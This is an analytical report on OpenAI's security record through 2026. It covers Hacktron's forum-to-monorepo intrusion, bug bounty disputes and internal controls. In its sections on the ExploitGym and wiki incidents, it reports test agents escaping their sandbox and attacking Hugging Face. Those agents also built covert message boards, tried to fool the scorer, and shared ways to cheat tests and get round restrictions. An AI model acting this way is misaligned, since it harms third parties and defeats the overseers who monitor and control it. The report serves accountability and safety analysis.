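OpenAI's revised policy on raising concerns, published in January 2026, allows employees to report concerns to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first, and bars retaliation against those who do so in good faith (OpenAI, 2026). This addresses the whistleblowers' complaint about prior consent, at least for current staff. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an outside assessment, called the policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company.

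Current and former employees still may not disclose trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. OpenAI justified this restriction by citing its technology's importance to national security. Critics of OpenAI's security could hardly object to that reason, but the restriction also limits what they can tell journalists.

The policy also separates security from safety. It classes security violations, such as bypassing access controls or mishandling restricted data, as misconduct, which the company investigates. Concerns about harm from the company's AI go to a review that is explicitly not a formal investigation. An employee's concern that too many colleagues can read the monorepo does not fit easily into either category, because nobody has broken a rule and no model has done anything dangerous. The policy invites reports of problems it does not list, so the employee could still report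 this concern.

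## What outside researchers found when they tested OpenAI's systems

Outside security researchers can describe OpenAI's weaknesses more freely than former employees can. They look for flaws an attacker could use, and they can usually publish how a flaw worked once the company has fixed it.

### How vulnerability disclosure works

A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it to the company in private and waits for a fix before publishing, because publishing earlier would give criminals instructions while the flaw was still open. OpenAI described the company's share of this work when it expanded Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. It said reports on their own "do not protect anyone", according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. Someone also has to confirm the problem, work out its impact, test a repair, coordinate the disclosure and help people install the repair.

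Many companies have bug bounty programmes, which pay researchers for reporting security flaws and set out which systems they may test. OpenAI takes reports through Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programmes.

A successful test is stronger evidence than an opinion about security, because whether the researcher got in is a matter of fact that the company can check in its own records. If OpenAI fixes a flaw and pays for the report, it in effect confirms that the flaw was real. But each test covers only one route at one time. Researchers also rarely publish their failures, so readers can't judge from the successes how often OpenAI's defences hold or whether a rival's are better.

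### The Hacktron test

Hacktron, a small security startup, tested OpenAI's systems in July, but most press coverage of the company dates from September 2026. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes the team as three researchers in India. The three, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, published their own account in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026).

The researchers started with OpenAI's community forum, which runs on software from the company Discourse. A flaw in the component that processed uploaded images gave them control of the forum's server. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Because OpenAI had misconfigured its login system, whoever controlled the forum could take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in there, without the victims having to click on anything.

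The researchers got into several OpenAI employees' accounts this way. They used one employee's Codex, which was connected to OpenAI's code on GitHub, to open a pull request in the monorepo. A pull request is a proposed change to code that takes effect only if somebody accepts it. The researchers chose a harmless change to prove their access without learning anything sensitive.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
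|---|---|
| 23 July | The researchers begin examining how the forum handles uploaded images |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | They gain control of the forum |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem to OpenAI through Bugcrowd |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They enter an employee's account, open the pull request, add this to their report and stop |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |
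| 27 July | Discourse has a fix ready |
| 28 July | Discourse publishes a security notice |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays the researchers $6,500 |
| 13 September | Hacktron publishes its account |

OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, about 14 hours after the first report and about seven hours after the researchers had finished showing that they could reach the code. But it learned of the intrusion from the researchers, and nothing in the published timeline indicates that it had noticed an outsider using an employee's account.

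The route took less than 72 hours from the discovery of the first flaw. Hacktron had started studying leading AI companies some months earlier and already knew OpenAI's services well enough to suspect that the forum would be a useful starting point. An attacker starting from nothing would have needed longer, though a patient one could have spent that time.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude for some of the hardest work. Plumb reports that one version struggled to make the attack on the image component reliable. The researchers then turned to the newly released Opus 5, which broke into their own practice forum in about four hours. Three skilled people might have managed this without AI, but presumably not so quickly.

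Hacktron sells security services and gains from the publicity, so its description of the possible access as "huge" deserves some caution. But its central claim is well supported. OpenAI confirmed the fix and paid for the report. It also asked Hacktron to remove the link to the pull request, which strongly suggests that the pull request existed.

### The dispute over Hacktron's methods

In a comment attached to the payment, OpenAI wrote that its bounty programme had "explicitly excluded" tests of the forum, and that the award was for the fault on OpenAI's side, "not the actions against Discourse".

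Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had been harsher. In a Slack channel he shared with the researchers, he strongly criticised how far they had gone to show the company's weakness. He later apologised. The New York Times saw the messages, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) retells the Times article at length.

Stuckey had some reason to be annoyed. OpenAI can't give strangers permission to attack another company's servers, and defenders who notice a break-in can't tell whether the intruder is friendly. The researchers also entered an employee's account after filing their first report, when they could have waited for an answer.

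But a hostile attacker would have ignored the exclusion. If the researchers had stopped at the forum, OpenAI might have treated their report as a problem with a customer message board. The exclusion also discouraged friendly researchers from examining a system that led to employees' accounts, the kind a company should most want them to examine.

Pedhapati told the Times that OpenAI still seemed to follow a startup's security practices, relying on other companies' services for critical infrastructure. He asked why it would run what he called its Manhattan Project on Slack. The question about Slack is fair, but reliance on outside services is a weaker explanation for what went wrong in July, because a mistake in OpenAI's own login system turned the compromised forum into a way into employees' accounts. Forum software written by OpenAI would also have had flaws, and fewer outsiders would have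 been looking for them. Hacktron has since found the same image component in products from several other companies, including Slack and Meta.

### The other researchers in the New York Times

The Times article of 29 September 2026, best known for the e-mails in which two employees warned executives about the testing of new models, also reported that independent researchers had found flaws exposing staff communications, internal code and users' chats. The researchers said OpenAI "initially disregarded them" when they contacted the company, according to the reprint in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper.

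Hacktron's case doesn't fit that description well. OpenAI questioned Hacktron's methods but fixed the flaw the same day, and Hacktron thanked the company in its post for its "fast resolution of this issue".

The Times's claim about staff communications is also stronger than Hacktron's account. The Times wrote that flaws had "allowed" researchers to view employees' messages, whereas Jaiswal and colleagues listed Slack and e-mail among the things they "could theoretically access". Pedhapati, quoted by 凤凰网, likewise described what the flaw could have let him see. Another researcher the article does not name may have gone further.

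The complaint about being disregarded fits the Objective-See Foundation better. In September, the non-profit, which studies security and privacy risks, told OpenAI about a flaw in the ChatGPT app for Macs. The app's parts check one another's digital signatures to block instructions from outside software. The researchers found a trusted part that would accept such instructions and pass them on. An attacker could have used it to read a user's chats and run commands that appeared to come from ChatGPT.

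Patrick Wardle of Objective-See called the flaw "insanely trivial" to exploit, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Mac App Flaw Could Expose Chat Logs, WIRED Reports* (2026). An attacker could exploit it only with malicious software already on the Mac, so it was much less dangerous than one that can be exploited remotely. OpenAI acknowledged the fix in its release notes on 25 September and paid $500, which Wardle thought was too little.

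Wardle told the Times that the report had made no progress in OpenAI's bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded promptly. Hacktron's researchers had also messaged friends at OpenAI. Personal contacts may explain some of the speed in both cases, and a researcher who knew nobody there might have waited longer. These are only two cases, though, and some delay is normal because bounty programmes receive many worthless reports.

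Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company takes security reports seriously and acts immediately on flaws that independent researchers raise. Hacktron's timeline supports this claim, but Wardle's account contradicts it. Pusateri also conceded that OpenAI needed to move faster. Employees told the Times that hackers were still warning the company about flaws it had not fixed.

Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told the paper that OpenAI's security looked to him like that of a research lab that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating its competitors than about protecting its infrastructure. This agrees with what Reuters's five sources said about management, but it is an expert's opinion, not a test result.

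### Other flaws in ChatGPT

The Mac app had exposed users' chats once before. On 2 July 2024 Pedro José Pereira Vieito, an engineer, pointed out on X that it stored conversations as plain text. Anyone with access to the files on a user's Mac could read them. Morris explains that OpenAI offered the app only on its own website, so it did not have to follow Apple's security protocols, which would have prevented this. By 5 July OpenAI had patched the app to encrypt the conversations.

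OpenAI had shipped the app without encryption, a basic precaution. But it fixed the flaw quickly, and the flaw concerned customers' privacy on their own computers, so it is weak evidence about how the company protected its research.

A more dangerous flaw became known shortly before the Reuters article. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) described how researchers at the company Parameter could hide malicious code in a ChatGPT conversation and share the conversation as an ordinary link. If a logged-in user opened the link, the code could read the user's private conversations and send them to an outside server. OpenAI graded the report P1, the most serious level on Bugcrowd's scale, and fixed the flaw on 26 October, two days before Parameter published.

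The reward was $5,000, which Willison (2026) called "a bit cheap" in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*. Low rewards matter because a researcher who finds a serious flaw can often sell it to someone else for more. Hale (2026) reported in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* that OpenAI was raising its bounties by 3 November.

Account flaws like Parameter's could put OpenAI at risk as well as its customers. In the Hacktron test, researchers reached OpenAI's code through an employee's ChatGPT account. A malicious link might have worked on an employee too. The intruder's access would then have depended on what the employee had connected to the account.

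### Hacktron and the complaint about shared code

Reuters's sources said anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Hacktron's account, published seven weeks earlier, confirms part of this.

The monorepo was on GitHub, and one employee's account was enough to reach it. It was also very large. Hacktron's pull request was number 1,186,742, and GitHub numbers pull requests and issues in a single sequence, so the repository had probably already had more than a million of the two combined.

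Plumb further supports the sources by pointing out that GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, so an account that can read one folder of a monorepo can read them all. Unless OpenAI had added its own barrier, the employee's account could have shown the researchers every project stored there. GitHub can require a colleague's approval before a change takes effect, but that limits only what an intruder can alter, not what they can read.

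The researchers did not read the code, so their test did not show how much the monorepo would have revealed. It may have contained OpenAI's training methods, or mostly the ordinary software behind its website and apps. OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls, but that claim is also untested. Hacktron wrote that it could access internal "repositories", but the pull request proves access to only one, and the researchers did not try to find out how much further they could go. They also did not copy anything in bulk, so nobody learned whether OpenAI would have noticed such copying.

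The sources also said that AI agents had made the monorepo's size less of a protection. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb much the same thing in September, saying that agents can navigate a codebase much faster than a human attacker. Hacktron used an AI model to break in, not to search the code, so its test is evidence that AI makes intrusion easier but supports the claim about size only indirectly.

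The test showed that a single account could still give an outsider access to the monorepo in July 2026, more than three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT. The earliest complaints were about a much smaller company, and no outside test from that period is public.

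## AI models that left their test environments in 2026, and the warnings beforehand

Some of OpenAI's models escaped their test environments about two weeks before Hacktron's researchers broke into the company in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and the models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had received several warnings, some from its monitoring tools and some from its staff.

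### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a test environment without direct internet access. To measure the most the models could do, it had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from helping hackers. The models being tested worked as agents, with many copies attempting different tasks at once. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, played a smaller part.

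The agents could download software from a service inside the test environment. They found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to reach the internet. They also turned it into a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Once online, they found login details that some Hugging Face users had left exposed, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

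OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026, describes the damage. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained some internal data and the credentials for several important systems. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of a server to having administrator access across several groups of machines. During the intrusion, they used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and a user's account at a service that OpenAI did not name.

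On 19 July agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets. These included credentials for the tool OpenAI used to watch for intruders. The company said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. In the report on Redwood Research's site, they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

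OpenAI first said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. But METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the models had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers. OpenAI later said that its scorer did not make the check the models were trying to get past, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

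### How OpenAI disclosed it

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity inside its network, and a day later staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI told Hugging Face immediately and the public on 21 July.

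That was much faster than after the 2023 forum hack, but OpenAI had less choice this time. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its evidence included the address of one of OpenAI's internal services.

In the first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, told the Black Hat security conference in August that staff had not realised the models had got out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

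The announcement of 21 July also didn't mention the first escape or the message board. OpenAI described both at Black Hat on 5 August, and three weeks later it described the warnings it had missed.

### The warning signs

The technical report lists three occasions before the attack when somebody at OpenAI saw part of the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
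|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The agents went on using the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the download service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |

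The alert of 27 June is the most damaging for OpenAI because what the responders learned did not reach the people who decided whether testing was safe. The responders worked out that agents were using the download service both as a message board and to move through the network. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for handling the crash did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

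The staff on call could reasonably have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, since a model taking a hacking test will probably scan a network. Besides restarting the service in July, OpenAI blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control, removed a shared password and told the software's maker. But it resumed testing before it understood what the agents had been doing.

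Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the report by saying that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI's report was milder, saying that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, said they "should have", which is closer to admitting fault. The post also conceded that weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated the early signs had contributed to the incident.

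OpenAI also admitted in the companion post that it had not used its system for monitoring models' chains of thought, the text in which they reason through a task, on these tests. It was already using the system on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI said its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

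That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since the attack and knew what to look for. But the agents' reasoning was often blunt, so even a fairly crude monitor might have caught some of it. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and others declined to take part because the hacking was unethical.

Outsiders have not checked OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. METR and Redwood examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request, and all three warnings came earlier. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) objected to the narrow scope in a letter to the company in September. OpenAI had little reason to invent failures, so the three it admitted very likely happened, though there may have been others.

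### The two employees' e-mails

Months before the models left their test environments, two employees e-mailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The New York Times saw the messages and reported on them in September, in the article that The Straits Times reprinted. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards.

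The Times wrote that OpenAI "ignored" the two employees, but the executives replied, so it would be more accurate to say that they heard the warning and decided not to act on it. Reporters read the e-mails, so the exchange is much better established than most claims about OpenAI from unnamed sources. The claim that nothing changed depends on the employees' word, but OpenAI's admission that its monitors did not cover the ExploitGym tests supports it.

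Of the warnings at OpenAI in the public record, these e-mails most closely match a later failure. The employees said that monitoring during tests was inadequate, and the same problem later let an attack continue for days during a test.

They may not have foreseen this attack. OpenAI began training the research model behind most of it in May or June, possibly after they wrote. The executives' reason also doesn't fit that model well, because OpenAI never planned to release it and had no launch date to meet. The exchange is better evidence of how managers generally weighed testing against speed than of why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

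According to 杨 (2026) in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, Pusateri replied for OpenAI that the company has internal channels for reporting safety concerns and had slowed some of its AI development. He did not dispute the e-mails in either remark. The internal channels are also irrelevant here, since these employees had already reached top executives.

In February, critics outside OpenAI had claimed that the company skipped safeguards its own policy required for a model called GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026). The safeguards were meant to catch a model working against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its policy required them only when a model with strong hacking abilities could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown it could do so.

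OpenAI's argument may have been right for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company could no longer rely on it by July, because the models that attacked Hugging Face worked independently for days. Several experts told Nolan that the attack seemed to meet the policy's highest level of danger, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether it agreed.

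### The wiki incident

On 4 September, Reuters reported another case that OpenAI had not disclosed, in Seetharaman and Satter's *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. A group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. Starting in May, the agents used it as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on tests and get around OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents created backups.

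Willison (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that these agents were working on a web research test, for which OpenAI had given them supposedly controlled access to the web. They misused that access and probably did not have to break out of anything, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had to get past restrictions on their access.

According to Nolan, the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or systems connected to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers took this as a sign that the company had noticed and shut the agents down. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the article and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

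Reports differ on how much pressure there was to stay silent. Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity, but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. Nolan made a stronger claim in Fortune, citing the Reuters article. She wrote that unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Reuters also described secrecy, but did not report that executives had told anyone to be silent, or say whether its sources were employees.

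OpenAI told Reuters it was false that its legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident". The denial does not cover whether anyone outside the legal team resisted a wider investigation, or whether officials had known about the wiki for weeks.

OpenAI also argued that the wiki activity did not belong in the August report because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. That argument is less convincing because the report also covers the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said the break-in was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but included it partly to give "a more complete account".

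On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged the incident on X and said it needed to expand its practices for disclosing such behaviour, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the incident. Two days later, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the incident but would not say when the report had arrived. If it arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had told a regulator about the incident while keeping it from the public.

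Researchers soon found that the agents had used other sites too. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, according to a Reuters article on Euronext's site.

The wiki incident is weaker evidence that OpenAI ignored a warning than the alerts of May and June are. If OpenAI learned of the incident only in August, it could not have used that knowledge to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Its failures would then be taking months to notice the incident and saying nothing about it until Reuters published.

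### How this differs from theft by people

In both incidents, OpenAI's own software left its test environment. The main victims were a business and a wiki that had no part in the tests, and nobody stole OpenAI's secrets. Afterwards OpenAI could read logs of what the agents had done and often their reasoning, whereas it would have no such record of an employee's private plans.

The remedies also differ, because better monitoring of models would not stop an engineer from plugging a recorder into the back of a television. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether an employee could have planted a recorder, and they do not make the allegation against Alfozan more or less likely.

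The e-mails show more about how OpenAI treated warnings. In them, executives gave a written answer that fits the complaint about management's priorities in the Reuters article that AsiaOne reprinted. But the two employees wrote only months before the models left their test environments, so the exchange can't show how managers responded to complaints made before ChatGPT's launch.

Some of the weaknesses would have helped a human intruder as well. OpenAI had given many test runs the same login for the download service, and agents turned that login into administrator access. A person who had gained the same control could also have read the 956 secrets. According to Reuters's sources, testing tools did not always get a security review. Such a review might well have caught the shared login, but it would probably have missed unknown flaws in another company's software.

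Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta lost control of models during tests. Both disclosed that their models had broken into real companies after a contractor wrongly left the models with internet access. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed the speed at which OpenAI and Anthropic were working. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Times that poor security and careless training were partly OpenAI's fault, but its competitors were not much better.

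## What OpenAI did about security, and when

Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company had invested in security years before ChatGPT. He gave no sums or dates, at least in the remarks that The Star reprinted, so outsiders cannot test the claim, though they can date what OpenAI did afterwards.

### The committee and the general

On 28 May 2024 OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Bret Taylor was its chair and Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). Eleven days earlier, Leike had published his complaints and news had broken that the Superalignment team no longer existed. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) treated the committee as that team's replacement. The dispute over safety therefore probably prompted the board to form the committee, although its remit included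 security and Knight sat on it.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board and the committee that June. His appointment is better evidence that the directors were worried about theft, because he had spent years dealing with foreign hackers. It also came at least two weeks before the public learned of the forum hack, though fourteen months after executives had told the board about it.

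In September, Altman left the committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI called the committee independent and gave it authority to delay the release of a model. It was more independent of management than before, but it was still a board committee rather than an outside inspector, and directors are unlikely to check individual engineers' access to files.

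OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), which set out the committee's recommendations, said the company was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation", so that employees see only the information they need. OpenAI set no date for finishing this work. Reuters's sources later said the shared code lacked such segmentation. The company also promised more staff for its round-the-clock security teams.

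### The tightening of 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI announced in *Security on the path to AGI* that it was raising its bug bounties. SecurityWeek reported that the top reward had risen to $100,000, and that OpenAI had hired the security company SpecterOps to run continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. Clients usually keep the results of such tests private, so the public can't tell what SpecterOps found.

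The Financial Times described a much broader tightening that July. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on several unnamed people close to the company, who described controls on staff, buildings and networks.

The main control on staff was "information tenting", which gave employees access only to projects they were cleared for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, for example, people working on the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who had also been admitted to the project. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that the policy restricted conversations about projects in shared spaces. OpenAI also vetted its staff more strictly.

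OpenAI installed fingerprint scanners at its offices and, according to Futurism, security airlocks. It also strengthened physical security at its data centres. It moved proprietary technology onto isolated computers and kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, partly to stop model weights from leaking.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation, which requires no break-in, so fingerprint scanners would not prevent it. Either OpenAI suspected that rivals were also stealing from inside, or DeepSeek's success made its executives take every kind of theft more seriously. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown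 signals new AI battle*, OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach.

Tenting evidently did not fully address the complaint that employees could see projects unrelated to their own, because a year later Hacktron reached the monorepo through one employee's account. Perhaps OpenAI put its most secret research in tents and left the rest of its code together, which would also fit what it told Reuters about separate repositories. The offline rule had gaps too, and in 2026 OpenAI's models escaped through a download service that needed a connection to work.

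### August 2026

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let workloads resume one by one. On 18 August it described the new rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The company now required stronger isolation for any workload that ran code written by a model. It rearranged its networks so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet. It also removed some shared services and cut back standing privileges, which are access rights that people or programs hold even when they don't need them. The last two changes would obstruct a human intruder as well as a model.

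Automated monitors were to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. In June, on-call staff had let the test continue after an alert. The new rule makes stopping the default, which is probably a bigger improvement than the deadline for alerts.

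OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which is partly true. On 7 August it had concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model that played no part in the attack, might have critical hacking abilities, and its policy called for extra precautions at that level. But the first restrictions came straight after the attack, and Greg Brockman conceded in *The Defender's Window* that the incident "showed that we underestimated" what the models could do. OpenAI seems very unlikely to have done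 all this in August without the attack.

That month Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. Only one person told Reuters this, according to AsiaOne. But OpenAI has since said, according to EconoTimes, that 25% of its product engineers took part in its previous security sprint, a short, intense effort to find and fix weaknesses. The two figures probably describe the same effort.

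In *The defender's window is closing*, OpenAI says it declared an internal "code red" and mobilised more than 250 people, telling them that the security work came before everything except critical business operations. AI agents scanned for flaws, tried to reproduce them and wrote fixes, while people reviewed the important changes. On the first day, staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues.

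That number is impressive, but OpenAI began partly with a backlog of existing findings, so some of the 53 were presumably known already. If a team can close an urgent issue on the first day that its managers make it a priority, the issue had stayed open because of a lack of attention, not because it was technically hard to fix. The employees who complained had said much the same about management's priorities.

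Follow-up checks also showed that OpenAI had added some fixes to its code but had not yet installed them on all its machines. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, since it could have reported only the fixes it had written.

### September to November 2026

In September, Pusateri conceded to the New York Times that OpenAI needed to move faster on reported flaws. His reply was the company's best-known public explanation that month. OpenAI took more concrete steps in November.

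On 2 November OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral Systems, an outside security company, would use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences in the next sprint. Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praised OpenAI in the announcement for "setting an important example". He was endorsing a plan that his own company would help carry out. The testing had not begun, and OpenAI had set no start date.

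OpenAI also raised its bounties again, to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*), far more than the $6,500 Hacktron had received. But a bounty helps only with systems the programme covers, and in July it did not cover the forum.

OpenAI partly closed that gap on 6 November, when it hired Hacktron. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) describes the job as testing whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services, the kind of connection Hacktron had exploited in July.

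| Date | Measure | Threat it mainly addresses | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2024 | Safety and Security Committee; Nakasone joins the board | All three: outsiders, insiders and escaping models | None known; the board oversees it |
| September 2024 | Promise to segment information and enlarge security teams | Theft by insiders, or by outsiders using their accounts | None known |
| March 2025 | Higher bounties; simulated attacks | Theft by outsiders | SpecterOps and independent researchers |
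| Reported July 2025 | Tenting, vetting, fingerprint scanners, offline systems | Theft by insiders and outsiders | None known |
| August 2026 | Isolation, monitoring and a training pause | Escape by models | CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's account of the incident, which is not a check of the new controls |
| August 2026 | Engineers reassigned; security sprint | Theft by outsiders | None known; the results are OpenAI's own |
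| 2 November 2026 | Further sprint; higher bounties | Theft by outsiders | Cathedral is to take part |
| 6 November 2026 | Tests of connections to outside services | Theft by outsiders | Hacktron is to run them |

OpenAI's response after August dealt mostly with models and hackers. The controls that would do most to stop a disloyal employee were the tenting, vetting and door locks reported in 2025, and no outsider is known to have tested them.

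### Does the recorder show the programme working?

OpenAI estimates that its staff found the recorder, a thumb-sized device behind a television, about two days after someone installed it. OpenAI told the FBI and gradually disabled Alfozan's access during the investigation, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

If staff looked behind the television during a routine search for bugs, the security programme worked as intended, but if someone was trying to fix the screen, OpenAI was lucky. None of the measures OpenAI has announced involves searching meeting rooms, so the find is little evidence of whether those measures work.

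The two-day count is also the one most favorable to OpenAI. Alfozan's alleged questions about meeting rooms began more than six weeks before the discovery. If investigators found dozens of recordings, as prosecutors allege, some of the recording probably went unnoticed for more than two days.

The recorder was also an exception in 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its models were responsible, Hacktron had to tell OpenAI about its own intrusion, and outside researchers first found many of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Widmann's claim that the programme was "doing its job" fits the recorder much better than the year's other incidents.

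### Did the big changes come only after embarrassment?

The dates from 2026 support the critics. OpenAI introduced the isolation rules, paused training and reassigned engineers within about six weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. It already knew how to do much of this. Before July, for example, it monitored many training runs but not the hacking tests.

OpenAI seems to have acted much faster on security after embarrassments, but it had taken some steps before them. Nakasone joined the board before the forum hack became public. OpenAI's promise to segment information came ten weeks after the news of the hack, at the end of a review that had begun before the news. The tents also seem to predate DeepSeek's model, because OpenAI was preparing to launch o1 by September 2024 and the secrecy around the project would have made little sense later.

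The record is also biased in the critics' favour. Companies seldom announce new security measures, and reporters seldom ask about them until something has gone wrong, so measures that OpenAI took in quiet years are less likely to be public. The tenting became known only because people close to the company talked to a newspaper. OpenAI could correct this bias by publishing when it introduced its main controls, which would reveal little to a thief.

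The Cathedral announcement is the hardest to attribute to a particular cause. It came a day before the Reuters article, and OpenAI may well have known the article was coming. But arranging for outside researchers to attack a company's systems probably takes longer than answering a reporter, and the sprint continued earlier work. OpenAI also already had plenty of reasons to act after the recorder case and the New York Times report.

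### What tighter access costs

OpenAI wrote in August that its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said that monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing power as running them. The delay may have cost more than the monitoring. OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold a month after the Hugging Face attack. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

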